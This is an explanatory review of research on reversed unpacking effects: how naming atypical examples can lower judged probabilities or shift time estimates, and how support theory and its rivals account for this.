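# Reversed unpacking effects: when naming atypical or implausible cases lowers a judged probability

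## What unpacking is and what support theory predicts

People often judge the same event to be more or less probable depending on how it is described. One way to change a description is to unpack it. A packed description names the event as a whole, such as "death from a disease". An unpacked description lists some of the event's forms, such as "death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease". The closing phrase, "or any other disease", is the residual category, which ensures that the unpacked description covers the same cases as the packed one.

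In the classic finding, people judge the unpacked description more probable, which psychologists call subadditivity. Some experiments have found the opposite. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, reported that the judged probability of the whole event can fall when the list names poor examples of the category. This reversed unpacking effect is also called implicit superadditivity. It matters to anyone who explains a risk by listing the ways it could happen, whether the risk is a hospital stay that an insurer covers or a catastrophe that an AI system causes.

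### Why both descriptions deserve the same answer

Two questions in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) illustrate the problem. One is about "death due to an accident" and the other is about "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident". Both wordings cover the same deaths.

Probability theory assigns a probability to an event, which is a set of cases, and the two questions describe the same set. Suppose that out of every 100 deaths, 3 come from traffic accidents, 1 from drowning or electrocution, and 2 from all other accidents. The answer to both questions is then 6%. Someone who knows none of these figures may guess badly, but should give the same guess for both wordings. Psychologists call this requirement description invariance, or extensionality.

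The longer question needs the residual category, "or any other accident". Without it, the question would leave out falls, fires and poisonings, and a lower answer would be correct.

Because the requirement concerns consistency, researchers can detect a violation without knowing the true probability. They randomly split people into two groups and show each group a different version of the question. The groups should know much the same things, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

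### Support theory

The standard account of these violations is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, introduced. In their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description, or hypothesis, has a support value, written s, which stands for the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. Take a hypothesis H and an alternative A, exactly one of which must be true. The judged probability of H rather than A is:

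P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

The judgment is H's share of the total support. That support can come from objective data, such as the homicide rate, or from resemblance. For instance, the support for "Jim is an engineering major" may depend on how closely Jim's personality fits the stereotype of an engineering student. Both examples come from *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997).

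The formula alone makes no prediction about unpacking. The prediction comes from an assumption about s, which Koehler and colleagues illustrate with homicide. Let H be homicide, Ha homicide by an acquaintance and Hs homicide by a stranger. Then:

s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

The left-hand inequality governs unpacking and means that listing the parts of H never lowers its support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, call it implicit subadditivity, because it compares a description that leaves the parts implicit with one that lists them. Under the right-hand inequality, explicit subadditivity, the support for the listed parts judged together is at most the sum of the support for each part judged separately.

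Suppose, for illustration, that s(H) and s(A) are both 40, so the judged probability of H is 40 / 80, or 50%. If listing the parts of H raises its support to 60, the judgment rises to 60 / 100, or 60%. Now suppose that a group reading the unpacked description answers 38%. If s(A) is still 40, s(H) must have dropped to about 25, since 25 / 65 is roughly 38%. Support theory rules out this drop because it assumes that listing parts already included in H can increase its support or leave it unchanged, but not reduce it.

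The theory does allow the same fall to 38% if s(H) stays at 40 and s(A) rises to about 65, which is the effect that unpacking the alternative should have. An experiment testing the assumption about H therefore has to keep the wording of A fixed. Koehler and colleagues proposed that support for an unlisted alternative can change with the hypothesis being judged, but in their model people discount the alternative more heavily when H has more support, which would raise the judgment of H further.

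### Reminding and salience

According to support theory, a list adds support for two reasons. It can remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked. It can also make possibilities more salient, so that people who had already thought of them give them more weight.

Two problems published by Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky in 1997 became the standard demonstrations. In the trial problem, people read a brief account of a criminal case. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and the other judged the probability of either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai recount in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that the median estimate was higher in the group that saw the two outcomes listed. Reminding explains this well, since people can easily forget about a hung jury when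 the question mentions only the absence of a guilty verdict.

The homicide problem compared "death from homicide" with death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger, each as opposed to accidental death. The unpacked version again received higher judgments. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, report Rottenstreich and Tversky's explanation that the longer wording may have brought to mind causes of death, such as crimes of passion, that the word "homicide" did not.

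Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted the effect three times but observed it only twice, and conclude that it is not robust. Two successes out of three are thin evidence for a general law. In both successful problems, the list divides the event completely, with no residual category, and names plausible parts. Neither problem therefore tests the theory's bolder claim that naming any part, however implausible, never lowers the judgment.

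Doctors show the classic effect too. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 physicians at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, of ectopic pregnancy and of "none of the above". The other half also gave separate estimates for appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that their answers should add to 100%. "None of the above" received 50% on average in the short version. In the long version, the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" received 69% in total, while the estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Appendicitis is a textbook cause of such pain, so it is hard to believe that the physicians with the short list had simply forgotten it, and salience probably explains part of the effect.

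In a further test, the researchers asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man admitted after a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four prognoses, which together covered every possible length of survival. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These add up to 164% instead of 100%. Forgetting is a less likely explanation here, because physicians know without being reminded that a patient might live for five years. Each group gave extra weight to the period its question mentioned.

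One objection is that the question itself carries information. A doctor asked "how likely is it that he will die within a year?" may assume that somebody has a reason to ask. Redelmeier and colleagues replied with a version that had only two outcomes. Among 149 medical students, those who judged the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital answered 78% on average, and those who judged the chance that he would die there answered 21%. These averages add to 99%, but they should add to well over 100% if being asked about an outcome were enough to inflate its judged probability. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other prognoses, which gave them less reason to read a hint into their own question. The researchers grant that the hint may contribute to the effect. The same objection applies to the reversed effect, because a strange example in a question may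 also lead people to wonder what the questioner has in mind.

Unpacking can also affect decisions, not just numerical estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a CAT scan of her head. When the text named sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% said yes. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, Fox and Birke (2002) found a similar pattern among lawyers, who gave higher probabilities to trial outcomes described in greater detail.

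### Judgments that add to more than 1

The 164% is an example of a wider pattern, which support theory explains by the same mechanism. Brenner and Koehler illustrate it with the Oscar for Best Picture. Five films compete and only one can win, so the five probabilities must add to 1. But a person judging film A compares it with "not A", a packed description of the other four.

Suppose each of five films has a support of 20. If "not A" kept the full support of the four films it contains, it would have 80, and film A would get 20 / 100, or 20%. The judgments for all five films would then add to 100%. If packing the four rivals together halves their support to 40, film A gets 20 / 60, or 33%. The same happens to every film, so the total comes to 167%. In an experiment of this kind, Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff to judge which of four social sciences a student was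 majoring in, given one course the student had taken. Only 7 of the 115 gave answers that totaled 100% or less.

A side result of that experiment is relevant to the reversed effect. Another group rated how closely each course related to each of the four majors and to "the social sciences as a whole". For French literature, the four separate ratings averaged 2.8 out of 10, with sociology highest at 3.5. The rating for the social sciences as a whole was 3.36, much closer to sociology's rating than to the average. The ratings for modern physics showed the same pattern, but those for statistics did not. Koehler and colleagues suggested that people judge the whole category by bringing to mind the member that fits best. If they do, a question that names a badly fitting member could lower the judgment.

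### Another finding called superadditivity

The term superadditivity is used for both the reversed unpacking effect and another result that has little to do with unpacking. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (1999), Macchi, Osherson and Krantz described conditions under which people's judgments of two complementary statements add to less than 1. In an invented example, people might give 40% to a statement and 45% to its opposite, for a total of 85%. Macchi and colleagues attributed totals above and below 1 to differences in how people recruit supporting evidence.

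This result and the reversed effect conflict with different parts of support theory. In the formula, P(H, A) and P(A, H) are shares of the same total support, so they add to 1 whatever values s takes, and a sum below 1 contradicts the formula itself. The reversed effect is consistent with the formula but contradicts the assumption that listing cases never lowers s(H). If people give 50% to a packed description and 50% to its alternative, and then 38% and 62% once the description is unpacked, both pairs add to 100%, as the formula requires.

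### Lists of alternatives and chains of steps

Adding detail to the description of an event can have opposite consequences for its probability, depending on the kind of detail. Brenner and Koehler illustrate unpacking with a man called Joe who will fly to Miami this year. Adding "for business or for pleasure" lists alternatives, whereas adding only "for business" sets a condition that narrows the event.

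A list of alternatives, such as "A or B or C", is at least as probable as its most probable member, because the list is true whenever that member happens. Its probability is at most the sum of its members' probabilities. For example, if three complications have a 10%, 5% and 1% chance of killing a patient, the chance that at least one of them does so is between 10% and 16%. Adding an alternative to the list, however unlikely, cannot lower the list's probability.

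People often break this rule. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) reports two studies in which participants very commonly ranked "A or B" as less likely than one of its members. The participants had not misread "or" as "one but not both". Their answers looked more like averages of the two likelihoods, and the average of a high likelihood and a low one is always below the high one.

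A chain of steps has the form "A and then B and then C," as when a wound becomes infected, the infection spreads to the blood, and the antibiotics fail. Each added step either lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. If the first step has a 50% chance, and each later step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the three-step chain has a 12.5% chance. It is therefore correct to judge a longer chain less likely, but it is a mistake to judge an event less likely because someone has listed more of its forms.

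The two structures often occur together, since each pathway in a list can itself be a chain. Suppose a list of fatal complications replaces "infection" with "an infection that spreads to the blood and resists antibiotics". That pathway is now less probable, but the deaths it no longer covers fall under "any other complication", so the probability of the whole event does not change.

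## Death from disease and time to finish a task: experiments that vary typicality

*Opening Pandora's box*, a conference paper that Hadjichristidis, Stibel and three colleagues presented in Siena in 1999, reported a result that support theory rules out. Students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

Unlike the lists in the trial and homicide problems, this one was incomplete. It named two causes that account for few natural deaths and left the main causes, such as heart disease and cancer, to the residual category. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, who recount the result, describe the named causes as having low support. They add that the drop recurred in follow-up studies with new categories, as long as the list named atypical members. The classic rise consistently failed to appear in those studies,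 even when the list named good examples.

The drop in judged probability is a bigger problem for support theory than the absence of a rise. The theory can allow for a list of cases that has no effect, but it is then little help in predicting whether a list will have an effect.

### Good examples and poor examples

Sloman and colleagues compared packed and unpacked descriptions of the same events, and varied how typical the named examples were. In one item, people judged the probability that a businessman does business with a European country. The unpacked description replaced "a European country" with "England, France, or some other European country".

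Unpacking had no effect on the judged probability when the examples were typical, but lowered it when they were atypical. For instance, participants gave lower estimates for "death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than for "death from a disease".

All three of those diseases are plausible causes of death, and pneumonia and diabetes each kill a great many people. But when someone mentions fatal disease, most people probably think first of cancer and heart disease. A list can therefore lower the judged probability even when every example on it is realistic and common.

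Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, who later followed the same design, wanted categories too large for people to think of every member. People asked about "a disease" don't think of every disease, so the wording can influence which ones come to mind. It has less influence when an event can happen in only two ways. The questions also spelled out the alternative, as in "as opposed to not travelling to any European city", which made it harder to misread the list as narrowing the question. Later experiments directly tested the objection that people misread it this way.

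### The narrow interpretation conjecture

Sloman and colleagues explained their results with the narrow interpretation conjecture, which starts from the idea that people judging a category consider only part of it. The word "disease" brings a few typical diseases to mind, and people base their judgment on those. Support theory makes much the same assumption about packed descriptions.

Support theory and the conjecture differ on what happens when a list supplies other examples. In support theory, a person who reads about pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis considers them in addition to cancer and heart disease, so the total evidence can only grow. According to the conjecture, the person thinks mainly about the three named diseases and may not think about cancer or heart disease at all. The phrase "or any other disease" still covers cancer and heart disease but does little to bring them to mind.

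The conjecture therefore makes its predictions from two properties of the named examples, their typicality and their support:

- Typical examples leave the judgment unchanged, because people would have thought of them anyway.
- Atypical examples lower the judgment if they have less support than the examples they replace.
- Atypical examples raise the judgment if they have more support than the examples they replace.

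An invented case shows how typicality and support can come apart. A motion-activated camera on an English farm takes a picture at midnight, and someone has to judge how likely it is that the animal in the picture is a bird. The word "bird" suggests robins and sparrows, which are usually asleep at that hour. Penguins and ostriches are atypical birds with almost no chance of being on the farm. Owls and nightjars are also less typical than robins, but they are active at night. Suppose that "not a bird" has a support of 30 throughout, and that the named examples completely replace the ones a person would otherwise have considered. Support theory's formula then gives these results:

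| Description | Support from the examples considered | Judged probability under the conjecture | Judged probability under support theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird | 10 | 25% | 25% |
| A robin, a sparrow or any other bird | 10 | 25% | 25% or more |
| A penguin, an ostrich or any other bird | 2 | 6% | 25% or more |
| An owl, a nightjar or any other bird | 30 | 50% | 25% or more |

Complete replacement is an extreme assumption. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai say only that people interpret an unpacked description predominantly through its named examples. If a reader gives equal weight to the robins and the penguins, support is 6, halfway between 10 and 2. The judged probability is then 6 / 36, or about 17%, a smaller drop than complete replacement produces.

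The same 17% could arise without any replacement. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggested that people might average the support of the examples they consider, rather than add it up as support theory assumes. Someone who still thinks of robins, but averages their support with that of penguins, also arrives at a support of 6. They also suggested that support could be negative, so that thinking of a penguin would count as evidence against the animal being a bird. All these accounts can produce a drop for penguins, no change for robins and a rise for owls, so the direction of the effect cannot show which is correct. To distinguish them, researchers need to control both which examples people have in mind and which ones the question names.

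### How firm the predictions are

The predicted rise would rule out a simpler explanation. If atypical examples only ever lowered the judgment, the cause might be their oddity, since a strange list might confuse people or make the whole question seem far-fetched. If a list of owls and nightjars raised the judgment, that would show that support matters as well. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai write that the 2004 experiments confirmed all three predictions, including this one. However, Sloman and colleagues report only the null effect and the drop in the abstract of the 2004 paper, so the rise is the less prominent finding.

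Because the conjecture predicts a rise, it can also explain some classic results. In the trial problem, a hung jury is less obvious than an acquittal but still realistic, so both the conjecture and reminding can explain why naming it might raise the estimate. This makes the two explanations hard to tell apart in this problem.

If researchers judge typicality and support only after seeing the results, they can attribute any rise in judged probability to the examples' high support and any fall to their low support. The conjecture is testable only if researchers measure both properties separately, ideally with people who do not take part in the main experiment.

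The prediction about typical examples is the easiest to refute, because any reliable rise in judged probability would count against it. The result from the Stanford physicians who saw the longer list of diagnoses does not count against it, even though that list included appendicitis. They estimated each diagnosis separately, and the conjecture is about a single judgment of the whole category. The experiments in *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) challenge the prediction more directly, since judged probability rose with typical examples and fell with atypical ones.

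### From probabilities to durations

If the conjecture describes how people think about categories in general, its predictions should also hold for other kinds of estimates. In their 2014 paper *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas tested this by asking people how long a task would take.

People tend to expect to finish tasks sooner than they do, an error known as the planning fallacy. In 2004, the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans proposed that listing the parts of a task could reduce this error. In one of their studies, people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. Drawing on support theory, Kruger and Evans argued that a list prompts people to consider parts of the task they would otherwise leave out.

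Unlike the alternative causes of a death, the parts of a task, such as showering and dressing for a date, all have to be done, and their times add up. Time estimates should still be consistent across descriptions, because "getting ready" and "putting on your shoes and doing everything else you need to do to get ready" describe the same job. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas replaced support with how long the named part seems to take. They predicted that naming an atypical quick part would shorten the estimate for the whole task, and that naming an atypical slow part would lengthen it.

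### Quick and slow parts of a formatting job

In the first study, 152 undergraduates at the University of Trento each saw a formatted dictionary entry for the word "morphology" and the same text without formatting. They estimated how many minutes they would need to make the plain version match the formatted one in a word processor. One group received only this description of the task. For a second group, the question added that the job included italics and boldface, among other things. For a third group, it added that the job included special phonetic characters, among other things. A separate set of people had confirmed that italics and boldface seem quicker and easier to add than special characters.

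The average estimate was 6.2 minutes when the question mentioned italics and boldface, 8.5 minutes when it mentioned no particular part, and 12.7 minutes when it mentioned special characters. All three groups had the same document in front of them, so they could see every change the job required.

The evidence that unpacking shortened estimates is stronger than the evidence that it lengthened them. Students who considered themselves good with computers gave shorter estimates, so the researchers adjusted the averages for self-rated skill. The adjusted averages were 6.3 minutes for the group that read about italics and boldface, 9.7 for the group that read the packed description and 11.5 for the group that read about special characters. The italics and boldface group differed significantly from both of the others, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between those two.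 The adjustment matters because it moved the packed average from about 2 minutes above the lower figure and 4 minutes below the higher one to about 3 minutes above and 2 minutes below. The students also rated their skill after making the estimate, so a student who had just predicted that the task would take a long time may have given a lower rating because of it.

A further difficulty is that the paper reports no measure of how typical the parts were. The check on the materials covered only how long they seemed to take and how easy they seemed. Italics and boldface are among the most ordinary kinds of formatting. If students would have thought of them anyway, the conjecture predicts no change, yet this list had the clearest effect.

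Anchoring could explain the results without typicality. A student might start from the time that the named part would take and then adjust upward too little to cover the rest of the job, so naming a quick part would lead to a shorter estimate than naming a slow one. Hadjichristidis and colleagues accept that anchoring could explain the first study but argue that it cannot explain the second.

### Undressing, dressing and the order of events

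The second study tested whether the position of a part within a task matters. The researchers told 101 Trento undergraduates to imagine that it was noon, that they had just been jogging, that a date would pick them up at 7 p.m. and that they had nothing else to do that afternoon. One group simply estimated how long they would need to get ready. Another group's question mentioned a step at the very beginning, taking off their shoes and jogging clothes. A third group's question mentioned a step at the very end, putting on the clothes and shoes they had selected.

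The researchers counted both parts as atypical because students who listed the steps themselves did not mention them separately. Undressing was part of taking a shower, and putting on the selected clothes was implied by broader steps such as "dress up".

Students estimated an average of 74 minutes when the question named the early part, 58 minutes when the description was packed, and 49 minutes when the question named the late part. These averages give men and women equal weight, although 80 of the 101 participants were women, who gave longer estimates in every group. The times at which students planned to start getting ready showed a similar pattern, averaging 6:07 p.m. for those who read about the early part, 6:11 for the packed group, and 6:35 for those who read about the late part.

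The trend across all three groups was significant, but the only significant pairwise difference was between the early and late groups. Comparing these two groups is also fairer than comparing either with the packed group, because only they read an extra sentence explaining that people think about various activities in such tasks. That sentence might have shifted estimates in either direction, but it cannot easily explain the 25-minute difference between the early and late groups' estimates.

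Anchoring on the length of the named part does not explain the disagreement either, because undressing is much like dressing in reverse and takes no longer. The early group also did not just add time for a step that the others had overlooked, because students who listed undressing separately allowed just over 4 minutes for it, far less than the gap between the groups.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues propose that people use the named part as a reference point in an imagined sequence. Someone who starts by picturing taking off jogging clothes has almost the whole task ahead, while someone who starts with the final outfit has almost all of it behind. Earlier research by Leaf Van Boven and Laurence Ashworth suggests that people imagine future activities more thoroughly than past ones, even when the activities are hypothetical. On this account, the more thoroughly people picture the remaining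 steps, the longer they expect them to take.

To look for signs of this, the researchers asked the students to list the activities they had considered and the time each would need. The late group did not leave activities out, listing 4.6 on average, compared with 3.7 in the packed group and 5.8 in the early group. But they allowed less time for each activity, about 9 minutes, compared with 13 in the packed group and 14 in the early group.

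These lists complicate the link with the narrow interpretation conjecture. Under that conjecture, named examples lower a judged probability by taking the place of better ones. Here, students still listed the other steps but gave them less time. However, they wrote their lists after making their estimates, so they may have recalled steps they had not considered earlier, or chosen times to fit the total they had already given.

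A follow-up with 67 people at the University of Leeds compared only the early and late wordings. Participants rated from 1 to 11 how far they had pictured or thought through what they needed to do. The average was 7.3 for the early wording and 5.6 for the late one (reported p = .032). The paper also reports an F value of 31.09 for this difference, which would imply a much smaller p value, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

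The follow-up also tested whether the late wording makes people feel that they have nearly finished. The groups did not differ significantly in how near the end felt, how rushed they were or how much they had left to do, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The only difference found was on the measure that the researchers' explanation predicted.

The activity lists count against another explanation, that students took the named activity as a hint about where the task began. If "getting ready" started with putting on the chosen clothes, a short estimate would be correct. But showering was the most common first item in both the late and packed groups, so students in the late group had not left out the beginning of the task.

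### The same task with typical parts

The third study repeated the date scenario with 125 students. It used two parts of the task that people commonly list without prompting, taking a shower and getting dressed. If the conjecture is right, naming either one should not change the estimates. The table shows the average estimates beside those from the second study.

| Parts named in the question | Late part named | No part named | Early part named |
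|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical: undressing (early), putting on selected clothes (late) | 49 minutes | 58 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Typical: showering (early), getting dressed (late) | 58 minutes | 49 minutes | 65 minutes |

The researchers found no significant differences between the groups when the named parts were typical, and they conclude that typical parts leave estimates unaffected. The averages support that conclusion only weakly. When the shower was named, the average estimate was 16 minutes higher than the packed one, almost the same gap as the 17 minutes for undressing in the second study. When the typical late part was named, the estimate was 9 minutes higher, whereas with the atypical version it had been 9 minutes lower. Both typical lists therefore differed from the packed version in the direction Kruger and Evans would expect, and the study may have been too small to detect a real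 rise. These averages can also vary between groups given the same question, as two groups of Trento students differed by 8 minutes on the packed version.

The typical late part, "getting dressed", and the atypical one, "putting on the clothes and shoes you've selected", describe nearly the same action. The second was atypical because students did not describe the step in those words. The contrast between the studies may therefore depend as much on how finely the question describes an activity as on how unusual the activity is.

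Even with these weaknesses, the duration studies limit what researchers can infer from an example's atypicality. In the second study, students listed neither named part themselves, yet estimates were much longer when the wording named undressing than when it named dressing. In the first, estimates for an identical document differed depending on whether the wording named special characters or boldface. To predict the direction of an effect, a researcher needs to know what an example leads people to think about, which is mainly how strongly it supports the event when they judge a probability, and how long the named part seems to take and where it falls in the sequence when they judge a duration.

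Spending estimates may behave similarly. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report that a 2016 study of these estimates also supported the conjecture's predictions. Spending, like duration, is a sum of parts, so a shopper who hears about one cheap item still has to pay for everything else in the basket.

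## A child and her pets: naming an example versus having it in mind

Naming an example in a question brings it to the reader's mind and also makes it part of what the reader is asked to judge. Support theory's reminding explanation relies on the first of these. If reminding fully explains the effect of naming an example, the example should have the same effect however it comes to mind. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested this in their 2001 experiment by having some students memorize an example that did not appear in the question.

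### What Sarah might hate

In one item, students read about Sarah, an energetic and happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. One group answered the packed question, judging how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Two other groups answered unpacked versions, with the wording "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". The last two groups answered the packed question after spending a minute studying a list of words for a later memory test. The list included tarantulas for one group and horses for the other.

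All five groups judged the same event, so anyone who thinks Sarah probably hates tarantulas should also give a high answer to the question about horses.

The researchers called tarantulas the representative example and horses the unrepresentative one. A tarantula is an unusual pet but an obvious one for a child to hate, so "representative" here must mean a good example of a pet that Sarah hates. The representative examples were therefore also the ones with high support, so the experiment cannot test the narrow interpretation conjecture's prediction that an atypical example with high support raises the judgment.

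The participants were 162 first-year students, 76 at the University of Durham in England and 86 at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. Each judged eight events in one of the five formats and then rated how representative the examples were. The ratings matched the researchers' expectations for seven of the eight events. The researchers dropped the eighth, for which students rated the supposedly unrepresentative example as more representative.

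The average judged probability for the packed question, with no example named or memorized, was 56.2%. The other four averages were:

| | Representative example | Unrepresentative example |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| Memorized beforehand | 55.1% | 55.0% |

Naming an unrepresentative example lowered the average by almost 12 points, while memorizing one lowered it by about 1. Only the group that read unrepresentative examples in the questions differed significantly from the packed group.

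### Why having an example in mind was not enough

Memorizing "horses" made no noticeable difference to the estimates. If people base their judgments on whatever examples are easiest to recall, it should have lowered them, as naming horses did. Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that an example affects the answer only if it is one of the things being judged. On their account, people asked about pets that a child hates still think of the obvious ones, even when a less obvious one is fresh in memory.

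This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the paper reports no check that students thought of horses when they reached the question about Sarah. Someone who learns "horses" for a memory test may never connect the word with pets. The result does show that recent exposure to a word does not reproduce the effect of naming it in the question. To learn whether people can think of horses as pets that Sarah might hate and still ignore them, the researchers would have had to ask students which animals they considered.

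The small number of events is a more serious weakness. Researchers can analyze such data by participants, to see whether the result would probably hold for other students, and by items, to see whether it would probably hold for other events. The drop for named unrepresentative examples was statistically significant in both analyses (p < .005 by participants and p < .05 by items).

The contrast between naming and memorizing depends on an interaction, meaning that the gap between representative and unrepresentative examples should be wider when the question names them than when students memorize them. The gap was 12.7 points for named examples and 0.1 for memorized ones. The interaction was clear by participants (p < .005). The researchers call it marginal by items, but they report only p < .14, well short of the usual cutoff of .05. With seven events, a few unusual ones can decide the outcome,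 so the item analysis is inconclusive. The experiment gives good evidence that naming an unrepresentative example lowers the judgment, but weaker evidence that memorizing one generally does not.

### Three repairs to support theory

The drop to 44.6% contradicts support theory, but Hadjichristidis and colleagues thought a small change could preserve most of the theory. They suggested negative support, averaging and replacement as possible repairs, and these mechanisms could also explain the drop for penguins.

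Invented numbers show how these repairs differ. Suppose the packed question brings two animals to mind, with support of 60 and 50, and the unpacked question adds horses, with support of 10. The sum rises from 110 to 120, but the average falls from 55 to 40. Converting support into a probability also requires a value for the alternative, that Sarah loves all pets. The table uses 90 when people add and 45 when they average, so the packed question gets 55% either way.

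| How people combine support | Packed question | Horses named | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing, as in support theory | 60 + 50 = 110 | 60 + 50 + 10 = 120 | 55% rises to 57% |
| Summing, with horses as negative support | 60 + 50 = 110 | 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 | 55% falls to 50% |
| Averaging | (60 + 50) / 2 = 55 | (60 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 40 | 55% falls to 47% |
| Summing, with horses replacing the weaker animal | 60 + 50 = 110 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 55% falls to 44% |

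Negative support fits the intuition that a child who would surely love horses seems less likely to hate pets. But enough negative examples would push the total support for the event below zero, and the formula could then produce a negative probability. More simply, if thinking about horses strengthens the alternative, that Sarah loves all pets, the judged probability can fall without any negative numbers.

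Under averaging, the length of a list does not matter, so ten examples with a support of 60 each give the same support as one. Even a fairly strong example lowers the judgment if it is weaker than the current average. For instance, adding an example with a support of 50 to one with 60 lowers the average to 55. Under negative support, by contrast, only an example that counts against the event can lower the judgment.

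Replacement keeps the adding rule but changes which examples people add up. It happens only if people stop thinking of a good example when they read a poor one. It should therefore not happen when the description keeps the good example obvious.

### Is Linda a journalist or a realtor?

Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood (1999) had already found, in *Similarity between hypotheses and evidence*, that some disjunctions (statements of the form "A or B") received less support than one of their parts. Hadjichristidis and colleagues recount one test, which described Linda as an outspoken, socially conscious, single woman. "Linda is a journalist" received more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor" (estate agent).

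The longer statement cannot be less probable. Adding up support that is never negative cannot make it seem less probable, but averaging can. If "journalist" has a support of 60 and "realtor" 10, the average is 35. Replacement does not explain the result well, because the longer statement still includes the word "journalist". Negative support could explain it, if being a realtor seems so unlike Linda that it counts as evidence against the whole statement.

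Carlson and Yates's rankings help separate averaging from negative support. In their second study, 174 students at Ohio University ranked events by likelihood, including "A", "B" and "A or B", and later said whether they thought each single event was more likely than not. Over 80% of the rankings placed "A or B" below at least one of its parts. Random ordering would produce this result two thirds of the time, since "A or B" would come first in a third of the rankings.

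The clearest results came from a problem about whether Syria and Israel would sign a peace treaty and whether Bill Cosby's television show would stay in the top ten. Of the 83 students who considered one event likely and the other unlikely, 78% ranked "A or B" between the two, as averaging predicts. Random ordering would put it there a third of the time.

Negative support might also explain that pattern, but it has more difficulty explaining the rankings of students who thought both events likely. These students ranked "A or B" below at least one of its parts in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the problem, even though a likely event should not count against a statement that includes it. Random ordering would give a figure not far below 74%, so this evidence favors averaging only modestly.

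The Linda result disappeared when the question was about a group instead of an individual. When Rottenstreich and colleagues asked for the probability that a randomly selected American has a certain job, people did not give the longer description less support.

### When people average and when they add

Hadjichristidis and colleagues proposed that the method depends on the kind of evidence people use. To judge Linda, they compare her with their idea of a journalist and their idea of a realtor, and the poor match dilutes the good one. To judge a randomly selected American, they think about how many people do each job. If 1 American in 1,000 were a journalist and 5 were realtors, people could easily see that 6 in 1,000 do one or the other.

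The same reasoning applies to the trial problem, where naming a hung jury raised the estimate. People can estimate how often juries acquit and how often they fail to agree, and add the two. The question about Sarah is more like the one about Linda, because students have to decide how well hating horses fits her description.

Some of the other evidence does not fit this division. Death from a natural cause is clearly a matter of frequency, yet naming asthma and the flu lowered its judged probability. The Ohio students had no character sketch to match against a stereotype when they ranked a peace treaty and a television show, but they still behaved as if they were averaging.

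Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Naive Probability*, distinguish intuition from deliberation. In their theory, intuition cannot do arithmetic and resolves conflicting evidence by compromising, so if event A seems likely and event B unlikely, the probability of "A or B" seems to fall somewhere in between. Deliberation can work with numbers, but it takes effort and memory. The researchers asked people to estimate the probabilities of real one-off possibilities, such as whether the music industry would embrace a more relaxed version of copyright law within ten years. The estimates broke the rules of probability in the ways the theory predicted.

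This account could explain why people sometimes answer questions about causes of death the way they answer questions about Linda. Frequencies exist, but a reader who answers quickly may never use them. The account also suggests that a question about a randomly selected American is easy because its wording prompts people to count. For a one-off event, there is often no single group of past cases to count, so people may have only a compromise between impressions.

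Random error is another possible explanation for at least some of these mistakes. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people's estimates follow probability theory except for noise in what they recall. Suppose that A has a 70% chance and B has a 1% chance. "A or B" then has a chance of at most 71%, so a small error can make it seem less likely than A alone. This explains why the mistake is more common when A and B differ widely in probability. It does not explain why the Ohio students made the mistake more often than random ordering would produce. It also does not easily explain the result for Sarah and the other items, because noise should affect both wordings alike and not make one group's average 12 points lower than the other's.

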